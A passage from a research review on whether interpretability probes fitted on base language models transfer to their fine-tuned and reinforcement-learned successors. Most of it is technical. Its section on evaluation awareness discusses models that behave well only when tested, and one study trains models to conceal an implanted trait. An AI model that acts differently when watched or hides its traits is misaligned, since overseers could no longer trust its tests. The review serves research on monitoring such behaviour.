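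They then compared the scores of matching heads in a language model and in versions fine-tuned to handle images. Within the Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, the correlations were about 0.77 to 0.98. When the two models were given different datasets, one textual and one with images, the correlations in the Vicuna family were still 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B, they were 0.04 to 0.08.

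The low correlation for Mistral is weak evidence about how it represents truth. Heads with the same number in two separately trained models need not do the same job, so the models' scores would correlate poorly even if both had equally good truth-related heads. The within-family result is more informative because it shows that fine-tuning leaves truth-related information in roughly the same heads.

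Choi and colleagues attribute this to how little fine-tuning changes the weights. They add that the changes are concentrated in early layers, while 16 of the 20 highest-scoring heads in one fine-tuned model are in layers 10 to 31. But those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so about 14 of the 20 heads would be expected there by chance. With so few heads, the difference is weak evidence that high-scoring heads are concentrated in later layers.

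The inherited scores have a practical use. Choi and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a factor that rises with its score:

factor = 1 + λ × (normalised Truth Score)

Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Scores from the original language model reduced its fine-tuned versions' errors about objects in images roughly as well as scores measured on those versions directly.

A stable score doesn't guarantee that a fixed probe would work, because each score comes from a probe refitted to the model being tested. Choi and colleagues also measure faithfulness to a supplied source rather than truth about the world, so an answer that places Paris in Spain counts as faithful if the source says the same.

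### A probe on models with altered beliefs

The studies so far assume that the successor still believes what the original model believed. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, applied a fixed truth probe to models whose beliefs they had deliberately changed. They trained models on about 40,000 synthetic documents at a time, such as letters and news articles about an invented AI, PRISM-4, that had some unusual trait. They wanted the model to believe the documents and take on the trait.

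They compared two ways of doing this. Direct training applies the documents to a post-trained model. Grafting trains the base model on them, records the change in its weights, and adds that change to the post-trained model:

grafted weights = post-trained weights + change learned on the base model

Nutter and colleagues fitted their probe on the unmodified post-trained model, not on a base model. They then tested it without refitting after further training, using two kinds of statement. The probe learned from 1,600 statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts, all unrelated to the documents. On statements like these, its average AUC was still 0.98 after direct training of Qwen3-14B and 0.99 after grafting. Its AUC on the unmodified model was 1.000, the same as on its training statements, so the test probably reused them. On topics left out of the probe's training,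 its average AUC on the unmodified model was 0.947.

The probe then had to separate real people, companies and objects from fictional and made-up ones, using statements such as "Harry Potter exists in the real world". Its AUC was 0.84 on the unmodified Qwen3-14B, 0.65 after direct training and 0.75 after grafting.

The probe's lower AUC probably reflects, at least in part, a real change in what the model represents as true, because the probe still worked on unrelated facts and the model's own answers had also changed. The probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55% after direct training, and to 25% after grafting. A truth probe evaluated against real-world facts will score worse whenever the model acquires false beliefs, even if it detects those beliefs perfectly, so a developer might mistake a change in the model's beliefs for a failing probe.

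The results on Llama-3.3-70B complicate this explanation. After direct training, the average probability that the model gave to made-up entities being real rose from 21% to 71%, nearly as large a change as Qwen3-14B's rise from 6% to 60%. Yet the probe's AUC for distinguishing real from made-up entities fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. The gap between the probe's average probabilities for the two groups shrank from 29 percentage points to 11, so the scores moved closer together but mostly kept their order. Either Llama still represented the difference but stopped expressing it, or the probe was measuring something other than the belief behind the answers.

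Later training can also raise a fixed probe's score. Nutter and colleagues then fine-tuned the altered Qwen models on conversations in which the model conceals its trait. The probe's AUC for distinguishing real from invented entities rose to 0.91, higher than on the unmodified model.

### When the prompt moves the direction

Nutter and colleagues repeated their test on ordinary facts with different prompts. The table's first column uses the bare statement, as in the probe's training. The other columns use prompts in the form a deployed model would receive. All figures are AUCs, averaged over layers and four traits.

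| Model | Bare statement | Served without a system prompt | Served with a PRISM-4 system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct training | 0.980 | 0.899 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct training | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.944 |

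The probe's performance is 0.129 lower on a directly trained Qwen3-14B with the PRISM-4 prompt than on the unmodified model with bare statements. When both models receive the same input, the drop is only 0.020 with bare statements but 0.095 with the PRISM-4 prompt. Training and the prompt make each other's effect worse in this model, so the drop due to training can't be summarized as a single number. In Llama-3.3-70B, direct training lowers the probe's performance by about 0.04 whichever prompt both models receive.

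A prompt can have a much larger effect on the geometry, even without training. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same statements in two forms, once alone and once with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They trained a separate probe for each form. For simple facts about cities, the two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles.

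Poulis and colleagues ruled out some trivial explanations. The two forms end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, but replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth becomes readable. Extra tokens in control prompts did not account for the effect either. Probes trained with differently worded instructions closely resembled one another, which suggests that the effect depends on whether the model has to judge the statement rather than on how the request is worded.

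The first probe may still work on the second prompt even if the two sets of weights are at right angles, because of the redundant coordinates discussed earlier. Poulis and colleagues therefore also tested each bare-statement probe on activations from the prompt with the question. The results varied by task and layer. Simple factual probes lost much of their accuracy in certain layers, and probes for counting tasks ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France") did clearly worse throughout. Arithmetic probes lost only some of their accuracy.

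Context can even reverse a probe. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements that a model processed under an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar result in Gemma-9B. A probe trained on only one of two kinds of trial had an AUC of 0.374 on the other kind at layer 40. A probe trained on both kinds reached 1.000, so the information was still present.

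Prompt format is a serious problem for comparisons between base models and reasoning models. Researchers normally give a base model plain text and a reasoning model a chat template, often with an instruction to think before answering. If they fit a truth probe to the base model and test it on the reasoning model in these formats, an effect of the prompt can look exactly like an effect of training. Giving both models identical text avoids this, as Tsatsos did with raw harmfulness prompts. Du and colleagues also describe one format for all their models, though they report worked examples before each statement in the main text and none in the appendix.

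Testing both models on identical plain text doesn't show how well the probe would work in deployment. A fuller design would test both models with and without the template. The drop in the probe's performance when the template is added to the base model's input would estimate the effect of the prompt, and the drop from the base model to its successor on plain text would estimate the effect of the training.

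### The missing test on reinforcement learning

No published study appears to have fitted a factual truth probe on a base model and applied it unchanged to a successor trained with RLVR. The closest result is the fixed probe on bluffing models described in the previous section, but that probe detected whether a conclusion followed from given rules, and the experiment started from a fine-tuned instruct model. Nutter and colleagues included DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that had already undergone large-scale reinforcement learning when they fitted their probe. The fixed probe kept an AUC of 1.000 after the model was trained on the synthetic documents, but this does not test whether a probe transfers across reinforcement learning. Poulis and colleagues say they did not test reasoning models.

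Refitted probes at least show that the information survives. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built a much harder truth test than the usual statements about cities. They made false statements by replacing the correct answer with a plausible alternative, so that "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" becomes a claim about the Marine Corps. Even with a million labelled examples, their strongest type of probe had an AUC of only 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.944 on the largest (72 billion).

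Wu and Wei also trained truth probes on successive stages of OLMo-3, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to the final models, one of which is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Post-training lowered the probes' error regardless of the number of labels. Truth became easier to detect, which fits the pattern in Tsatsos's harmfulness probes and in Du and colleagues' results for Llama on cities. However, Wu and Wei fitted a new probe at every stage, and they assume that probes will be retrained for each new model.

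There is even less research on whether a model can tell that a question has no answer. The nearest 2026 work, *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trains probes to detect unanswerable questions, freezes them along with their scaling, and applies them to other subject areas within the same model. No study seems to have applied such a probe, trained on a base model, to a fine-tuned successor.

OLMo-3-32B's public checkpoints make a proper test of truth probes possible. They come from before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and from early and late in reinforcement learning. Nutter and colleagues used these checkpoints to study grafting and fitted a truth probe on OLMo-3-32B, but their tables of probe drift cover only Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

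## Sentiment, reasoning steps and evaluation awareness

Researchers have studied several other concepts in base models and their successors, but they have rarely used the same probe on both. The four main studies differ in what they transfer from one model to the other.

| Concept | Training between the models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Instruction tuning | Accuracy of a base probe after a learned map has adjusted it |
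| Current step of a solution | Instruction tuning or distillation | Accuracy of an unchanged base probe |
| Evaluation awareness | SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | Angles between directions computed separately at each stage |
| Backtracking | Distillation | Effect of adding a base direction to the successor's activations |

Only an unchanged probe shows directly how a monitor left in place would perform. A mapped probe shows that the activations of two models correspond, and a small angle between the two models' directions makes transfer likely but doesn't test it. Adding a direction to a model's activations shows how the direction affects the model, which probes don't measure. None of the four studies applied an unchanged probe to a model trained by reinforcement learning, so the entity-binding probe on Olmo-3-7B remains the best such evidence for a concept unrelated to safety.

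### Sentiment, carried through a map

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a probe built on one model can work on another after a kind of translation. Their sentiment probe is a difference of means from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews, with the threshold halfway between the two class means. It reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the network.

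The translation is a linear map. Both models process the same unlabelled prompts, and a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) learns to predict the second model's activation y from the first model's activation x:

y ≈ xW + b

To transfer the probe to the second model, Armstrong and colleagues pass the first model's activations for the 100 labelled reviews through the map. They then recompute the class means and the threshold from the mapped activations. The second model never has to process the labelled reviews.

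They score the carried probe by its recovery, which compares it with a probe fitted directly to the second model:

recovery = (carried probe's accuracy − 50%) / (refitted probe's accuracy − 50%)

If the refitted probe is 90% accurate and the carried one 86%, recovery is 36/40, or 90%. A recovery above 100% means the carried probe did better than the refitted one.

Armstrong and colleagues tested four base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B), each paired with its instruction-tuned version. They also transferred a second kind of direction between the models in each pair, which picks the correct answer to a question from several candidates. For that direction, the baseline in the formula is the model's accuracy without it, so a useless direction can score far below zero. The table gives average recovery for the four pairs.

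| What the direction reads | Map trained on general questions | Same map plus unlabelled task text | Random direction, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90% | 101% | −3% |
| Correct answers, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 85% | 99% | −19% |
| Correct answers, ARC (school science) | 44% | 80% | −132% |

The map's training text matters so much because a regression can't estimate the map along directions in which its data never vary. Along each principal direction of the training data, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the probe, where s is the total squared variation of the data along that direction and λ is the penalty. Suppose that two models have identical activations, so the probe (1, 1) should carry over unchanged. If λ is 1, and s is 99 for the first coordinate and 0.25 for the second, the carried probe is (0.99, 0.20), which points 34° away from the correct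 direction.

Across 110 pairs of instruction-tuned models, the sentiment probe was 57.5% accurate when the map was trained only on school mathematics problems and 81.7% accurate when it was trained on general questions. Adding 256 unlabelled reviews raised this to 89.6%, about the same as the refitted probes (89.5%).

How well a mapped probe works therefore doesn't predict how well an unchanged probe works, or the reverse. The map can rotate the probe's direction, and recomputing the threshold corrects any shift, so recovery could be 100% on a successor where the original weights do no better than guessing. In the example with identical models, the unchanged probe would work perfectly even though the mapped one would not. A base model and its instruction-tuned version have activations of the same length, so Armstrong and colleagues could have applied the base probe without a map, but they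 don't report this comparison.

High recovery is also weak evidence that a successor inherited anything from its base. When the map was fitted on data that included reviews, sentiment probes from the base models reached an average recovery of 93% on instruction-tuned models other than their own successors. Lee and Kondor transferred a sentiment probe from Pythia-70m to the larger Pythia-410m, a separately trained base model. The transferred probe reached an AUC of 0.875, against 0.885 for a probe trained on the larger model. An unchanged probe could not run on Pythia-410m, because it has 512 weights and that model's activations have 1,024 numbers.

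The results comparing base models with their own instruction-tuned versions come from four pairs and a single random seed. They suggest that sentiment probably remains linearly readable after instruction tuning and that a linear map can probably describe most of the change, but the size of that change is still unclear.

### Which step a solution has reached

The unchanged probes come from *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which compares Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned and R1-distilled successors. Each model solved grade-school math problems. The prompt required numbered steps and a marker before the final answer. Sun and colleagues recorded the activation just before each step began. For each step number, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish the activations before that step from those recorded at other points in the solution.

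The table shows how accurate the base model's probes were on the two successors, averaged over all layers.

| Position | Instruction-tuned successor | Distilled successor |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Before step 2 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Before step 3 | 90.6% | 82.4% |
| Before step 4 | 87.1% | 85.9% |
| Before step 5 | 87.9% | 88.8% |
| Before the final answer | 92.0% | 90.5% |

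Sun and colleagues emphasise the results at the best layer for each case, which exceed 90% for nearly every pair of models. However, choosing the layer by its score on the target model favours the probe. Only 17 of the 36 averages they report for all directions of transfer exceed 90%, although they describe the averages as mostly above that level.

These accuracies should also be compared with a baseline. In a solution with five steps and a final answer, a probe that always predicted "not step 4" would be right at five of the six positions, or 83% of the time. The averages for steps 3 to 5 are not much better than that. Sun and colleagues did train control probes on shuffled labels, and these were only 59% accurate. But they weighted the training examples so that "yes" and "no" counted equally. A probe trained this way without useful information will predict "yes" far too often, so its accuracy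 can fall well below that of a probe that always predicts "no". Reporting AUC would have avoided this problem.

Step 1 is easy for a different reason. The token before it is normally the end of the prompt, which is the same for every problem. Step 2 and the final answer are therefore the best evidence in the table that a base probe works on the distilled model.

A probe could also do well by detecting how much the model has already written, since later steps come later in the text. Shuffling the labels does not control for this. Two other results from Sun and colleagues are partial evidence against this explanation. Probes trained on the grade-school problems also worked on harder competition problems, with a best-layer accuracy of 98% for step 3 and 91% for step 4. And each model in the comparison processed its own solutions, which had a median of six steps for the base model, four for the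 instruction-tuned one and five for the distilled one. Differences in the text should make transfer harder, so successful transfer is stronger evidence here than it would be on identical text.

Sun and colleagues conclude that distillation mostly preserves the structure of the reasoning steps but lets probes detect at an earlier layer that the final answer is approaching. At layer 0, refitted probes detected this with over 99% accuracy in the distilled model, 93% in the base model and 80% in the instruction-tuned one. Layer-0 activations contain little besides the current token, so the distilled model may just write a more predictable token before its final answers. That would be a change in formatting, not in how the model represents progress.

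### Problem difficulty under reinforcement learning

There is evidence from reinforcement learning itself for a related feature, problem difficulty, though only from refitted probes. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes to predict difficulty ratings from activations at the end of the prompt and measured the rank correlation between predictions and ratings. Their models include the four base models and four distilled successors from Tsatsos's harmfulness study. For competition problems rated by how often people solve them, the best probe's correlation was 0.838 to 0.860 on the base models. It was 0.004 to 0.011 higher on three of the distilled models than on their base models, and 0.009 lower on the fourth, the distilled Qwen2.5-32B.

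Lugoloobi and Russell then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, with a variant of GRPO on 8,890 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They refitted the probes at every checkpoint. Probes for the human-based ratings stayed stable or improved. Probes for a second set of ratings, based on how often other language models solve a problem, performed worse, with losses of up to 50% in the early and middle layers.

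Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the human notion of difficulty and overwrites a noisier one. But the human-based ratings are for competition mathematics and the model-based ones are for grade-school word problems, so the difference could come from the problems and not from who attempted them. They also tracked only one run per model and never applied the starting model's probe to a later checkpoint.

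### Evaluation awareness across the stages of OLMo 3

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Auditors want to detect it because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured it in the public checkpoints of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models.

Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe's direction is the difference between the mean last-token activations for the two framings. The researchers tested whether the probe could distinguish 100 questions in the MASK honesty benchmark from 100 real ChatGPT conversations. The AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of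 every final model. At several OLMo layers it fell below 0.5, meaning that the probe tended to score the real conversations as more like evaluation than the benchmark questions. The two sources also differ in topic, style and length, so the probe may partly detect typical features of benchmark questions.

Heidari and colleagues computed a new direction at each stage of training. They also had GPT-5.4 rate 3,000 responses to MASK questions from 0 to 3 for how clearly each showed awareness of being tested. The last two columns give the share of responses that scored above 0.

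| Stage | Cosine with base direction, 7B | Cosine with base direction, 32B | Stated awareness, 7B | Stated awareness, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 0.72 | 0.83 | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 0.72 | 0.83 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think (after RLVR) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 3.2% | 6.1% |

From the base model to the SFT stage, the direction turned by about 44° in the smaller model and 34° in the larger one. It hardly moved after that. The directions at any two later stages, including those before and after reinforcement learning, had a cosine of at least 0.998, which is an angle of less than 4°.

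Both numbers come from raw cosines, which a few very large coordinates can dominate. The study has no control directions, so we can't tell whether other concepts turned as far. Heidari and colleagues used each model's own chat template but ran the base model by direct generation, so the base model may have received its prompts in a different format. The probe reads the last token, which a template would supply, so format could account for part of the 44°.

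If the raw cosines are a good predictor of probe transfer, a probe fitted after SFT should still work on the Think model, but one fitted on the base model is less likely to. Heidari and colleagues had every checkpoint needed to test this but did not report transferring a probe from one stage to another.

### Represented and stated awareness

A probe for evaluation awareness would be more useful if its score predicted when a model says it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues compared the two prompt by prompt and found almost no relation. At the layer where the correlation was strongest, the rank correlation was at most 0.05 in the base models and about 0.15 in the Think models. In the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the best random direction did nearly as well as the probe (0.124 compared with 0.159). In the larger Think model, the probe did worse than a random direction.

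Even the small rise from 0.05 to 0.15 may not reflect a closer link. When nearly all responses score 0, the correlation can't be high however good the probe is. If a share p of responses score above 0, the largest possible rank correlation is about

√(3p(1 − p))

For the smaller model, this gives a maximum correlation of 0.12 at the base stage, where p is 0.5%, and 0.31 at the Think stage, where p is 3.2%. The observed correlation is about two fifths of the maximum at the base stage and half at the Think stage, so most of the rise in correlation could come from the model mentioning tests more often.

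Reinforcement learning does seem to affect how often models state that they are being tested. In the larger model, stated awareness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% between DPO and Think, while the direction stayed almost the same. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) describes a stronger case. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think differs from OLMo-3-32B-Think only in having about three more weeks of RLVR, and it states that it is being tested roughly twice as often. These percentages depend on the judge's instructions. When Heidari and colleagues used a looser scale from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% of the responses from OLMo's post-trained stages scored above 0. Most of the high-scoring responses they read by hand contained reasoning about an assigned role and no mention of a test.

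The direction still has some influence on what the model writes. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the judge's average score by up to 0.7 points in the smaller Think model and 0.2 in the larger one. Heidari and colleagues say in their abstract that this effect grows at each stage of training, but that is true only of the smaller model. In the larger one, the effect was strongest in the base model, weaker at the SFT and DPO stages, and somewhat stronger again at the Think stage. So the same push can have different effects at stages whose directions are nearly identical.

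### A direction that gains a new effect

Backtracking is a clearer example. Reasoning models often write "Wait" partway through a solution and try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues traced part of this behaviour to a direction that already exists in the base model (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025).

GPT-4o marked the sentences where backtracking begins in 300 reasoning traces. The researchers then ran the traces through base Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its layer-10 activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each marked sentence, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They computed a direction as a difference of means over these activations, then added it at various strengths to the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as that model solved problems.

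The distilled model began to write "Wait" much more often. The base model's direction worked about as well as one computed from the distilled model's activations, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.74. But neither direction made the base model write "Wait" at any strength tested.

A probe can't detect this kind of change. Call the direction v, and let g describe how strongly later layers convert a small movement of the activation into a preference for "Wait". Adding αv to the activation changes the log-odds of "Wait" by roughly

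α(g·v)

Suppose that g·v is 0 in the base model and 0.5 in the distilled one. Adding 8v then leaves the odds of "Wait" unchanged in the base model but multiplies them by e⁴, or about 55, in the distilled model. A probe's score, w·x + b, does not depend on g. If both models have the same activations at layer 10, every probe at that layer has the same scores and accuracy in both, even though adding v now affects the distilled model's behaviour.

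In Du and colleagues' chat models, the base model's truth direction still worked, but its refusal direction did not. The backtracking direction differs from both because it has no visible effect in the base model but a large effect in the model later trained from it.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking mainly by counting words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", but heavy steering produces these words without the useful behaviour. In one example, the distilled model kept repeating itself about whether 1,011 is prime. When steering used the distilled model's own direction at its most effective setting, the two words made up 52% of the output. A count of zero in the base model shows only that it never wrote "Wait", and the direction could have other effects there that nobody counted. The study also covers only one pair of models.

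The direction also makes a poor probe for backtracking, because it is active throughout much of the distilled model's text and its strength does not reliably indicate where the model backtracks. Researchers looking only for accurate backtracking probes would probably have missed it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

It isn't clear what the direction represents in the base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues say in a forum post about the work that they looked into whether it represents something like uncertainty but reached no conclusion. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) make that guess more plausible in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, OLMo 3 Think, Qwen 3 and the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen. Whenever a model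 proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then took the difference between the mean activations for high and low ratings as a confidence direction.

Adding the confidence direction just after a proposed answer lowered the probability of a backtracking word as the next token by 0.22 to 0.34, and subtracting it raised that probability by 0.36 to 0.42. A direction computed from backtracking itself changed these probabilities about as much but had far less effect on the confidence ratings. This suggests that confidence is distinct from backtracking and influences it. Cheng and colleagues studied only finished reasoning models, so their results can't show whether the base models already had the same confidence direction, or whether it is the direction Ward and colleagues found.

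## Transfer at the input text and at the answer position

Tsatsos's harmfulness probes, which transferred well, read the last few tokens of the request. The fixed probes whose thresholds failed on bluffing models read the token just before the verdict. Those studies also differed in concept, model and training, so they can't show whether the position mattered. Laubrock tested this by reading the same property at both positions in the same prompts. Probes on the text lost little performance when moved between a base model and its successor, while probes on the last token of the prompt lost a lot.

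### One prompt, two places to read

The probed property is authorship. Each prompt presents a German text, asks whether a human or an AI wrote it, and ends with "Antwort:" ("Answer:"). Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so activations at the text's tokens can't depend on the question that follows. The model computes its answer from the activation at the last token, which draws on the whole prompt. Training that changes the answer is therefore likely to change this activation, but it may leave those at the text's tokens unchanged.

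Laubrock used six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3-8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B, and Apertus 1.5 8B. OLMo 3's main successor was the reasoning-trained Think version. No model wrote reasoning before answering, because the study took each answer from the next-word probabilities. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, some by people and some by AI.

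At each layer, Laubrock trained a probe on one model and tested it on the other, in both directions. The transfer loss is how far the probe's d′ fell below that of a probe trained and tested on the same model. When probes read the average activation over all tokens of the input text, the average loss was at most 0.15 at every depth. At the last prompt token, the loss grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. If a probe starts with a d′ of 2 (an AUC of 0.92), a loss of 0.15 lowers its AUC to 0.90, a loss of 0.7 to 0.82, and a loss of 1.9 to 0.53.

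Misplaced thresholds don't affect AUC, so these losses reflect changes of direction. The study standardised each model's activations with that model's own means and spreads. This partly refits the probe, so a monitor left unchanged could do worse.

The result for the text is less solid than it looks, because many scores were at the maximum the test could measure, which could hide a large loss. This was true of 89% of the text probes' scores on the textbook summaries and 67% on the newspaper segments. The chat messages are the only real test, and the largest loss on them in any model was 0.16.

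The authorship cues also come mostly from vocabulary. On the chats, a classifier using word counts reached a d′ of 1.73, compared with a median of 1.35 for probes at the last token two thirds of the way up the network. A probe on the text's initial token vectors, before any layer had run, reached 1.48. A text probe can therefore do well by detecting word choice, so its transfer is weak evidence about how probes for more abstract concepts would transfer.

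Part of the contrast could also arise because averaging over many tokens removes noise, while a single token gets no such benefit. Applying a probe at a different position can also make it less accurate, even if the model has had no further training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that a direction fitted at a text's last token did not transfer to scoring every token and keeping the highest score. However, a general measure of similarity between activations was higher at the text than at the last token, which supports the contrast, although Gemma 3's text activations also changed noticeably.

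Refitting the probes at the last token doesn't always restore their performance. In four of the six model families, refitted probes did worse on the successor for at least one kind of text. On the textbook summaries, their d′ in the upper layers fell by 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B and by 0.70 in OLMo 3 Think. Refitted probes showed no decline in OLMo 2, and in Apertus they did worse on chats but better on newspaper segments. In some models, then, post-training both changed how authorship information is encoded at the answer position and made it harder for linear probes to detect.

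### Answers that rank texts the wrong way round

The models' own answers were much worse than the probes. Laubrock scored each answer by how much more probable "AI" was than "human" and calculated d′ from those scores. Many d′ values were near zero and some were negative. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, but only 8 of 18 combinations of model and text type got worse under all three wordings of the prompt.

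A probe can outperform a model's answers because the model's threshold for choosing between answers is misplaced. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The conclusion followed in half of the cases, but the model always answered YES. A probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.964. The difference between the model's scores for YES and NO had an AUC of 0.887, and moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The base version had the same bias towards YES, so post-training did not create it.

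That explanation can't account for answers that are worse than chance. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which is an AUC of 0.24. It usually gave human-written text a higher "AI" score than AI-written text, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

A model can rank texts in reverse order without reading its own representation backwards. In the Gemma 3 models, Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspaper segments to the chat messages, and the probe also ranked them the wrong way round, with a median d′ of about −0.5. Features that mark AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat, so a model that applies one rule to every text could do well on one kind and worse than chance on another.

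### The stage at which the answers changed

Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, the d′ of OLMo 2's answers fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage, and was −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after RLVR. Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed within 0.04 of zero through reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. On the newspaper segments, OLMo 3 Think's d′ fell from 0.60 to 0.08 after supervised fine-tuning and ended at 0.04. OLMo 3 Instruct was an exception on the chats, where its d′ fell only at the DPO stage.

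These figures describe answers, and Laubrock measured probe transfer only between base and final models, so the study can't show how much of the loss at the last token came from reinforcement learning. In all these models, reinforcement learning also came after supervised fine-tuning had changed the answers. A version of OLMo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model would be a better test. The paper lists this model but gives no separate results for it.

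### Model stitching

Probes can't show which parts of a network are responsible for a changed answer. Model stitching can narrow this down by depth. It joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, the procedure on the textbook summaries was:

1. Run the prompt through the first 8 layers of the base model.
2. Pass the residual stream at every position, unchanged, to layer 9 of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.
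3. Let the SFT model's remaining 24 layers produce the answer, and compute d′ over all the texts.
4. Repeat with the models' roles exchanged.

The base model alone scored 0.43 and the SFT model −0.04. A hybrid with 8 base layers below 24 SFT layers scored 0.59, so replacing the lowest quarter of the SFT model's layers was enough to recover the base model's performance. The reverse hybrid, with 8 SFT layers below 24 base layers, scored −0.50. OLMo 2 gave a similar result but needed 16 base layers to match the base model's score. Because the score depended mainly on the lower layers, post-training must have changed more than the last steps before the answer.

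A score of −0.50 is also far below that of either parent, which is a reason for caution about the method. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small image networks could reach high accuracy even when the stitch fed a late layer's output into a much earlier layer of another network. They suspected that the trained connector had found a new solution instead of matching the representations. Laubrock used no connector, which is possible because both models descend from the same weights. As a control, Laubrock stitched the same models on a factual task that post-training had hardly affected, and the hybrids stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range. However, the models were good at that task, and small disturbances can reorder texts more easily when a model is close to chance. Stitching shows which model's weights are enough to produce the difference, but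 not where the model computes it.

On the chats, early base layers removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning. The first 8 SFT layers did not produce the effect in either model, but the first 16 did.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, so it can also locate a change by position. Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that copying from a run with the behaviour into one without it shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which are necessary for it.

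Laubrock copied between models instead of between prompts. For Apertus, the steps were:

1. Run the SFT model on a prompt and save its activations after layer 16.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt as far as layer 16.
3. Replace its activations at chosen positions, such as the text's tokens, with the saved ones.
4. Let the base model finish, and measure the answers' d′ over all the texts.

The table gives the results on the textbook summaries, in both directions. The text ranges for OLMo 2 cover all 12 layers tested.

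| Model that receives activations | Unpatched | Other model's text activations | Other model's activations after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus, SFT | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2, SFT | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |

Swapping the text's activations between the models halfway through the network had almost no effect, but swapping the activations at the question and answer cue transferred the whole difference between the models, and sometimes more.

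The models may still represent the text differently despite the null result at layer 16. Attention in layers 1 to 16 has already carried information from the text to the later tokens, and changing only the text's activations leaves that information in place. Patching at lower layers showed a difference in Apertus. Inserting the SFT model's text activations at layers 2 to 12 lowered the base model from 0.43 to between 0.21 and 0.33. Inserting the base model's text activations at layers 4 to 12 raised the SFT model from −0.04 to between 0.10 and 0.26. Patching the text from layer 14 upwards had no effect. The instruction before the text also carried part of the difference in the lower layers of both models.

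The text probes missed the change in Apertus, but patching revealed it on the textbook summaries, where nearly all of those probes were at ceiling. In OLMo 2, the largest loss of any text probe (0.54) was in the top layers on the same summaries, but exchanging the text's activations there had no effect on the answers. A probe's transfer loss can therefore miss a change that affects behaviour or reflect one that doesn't.

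### Negated statements

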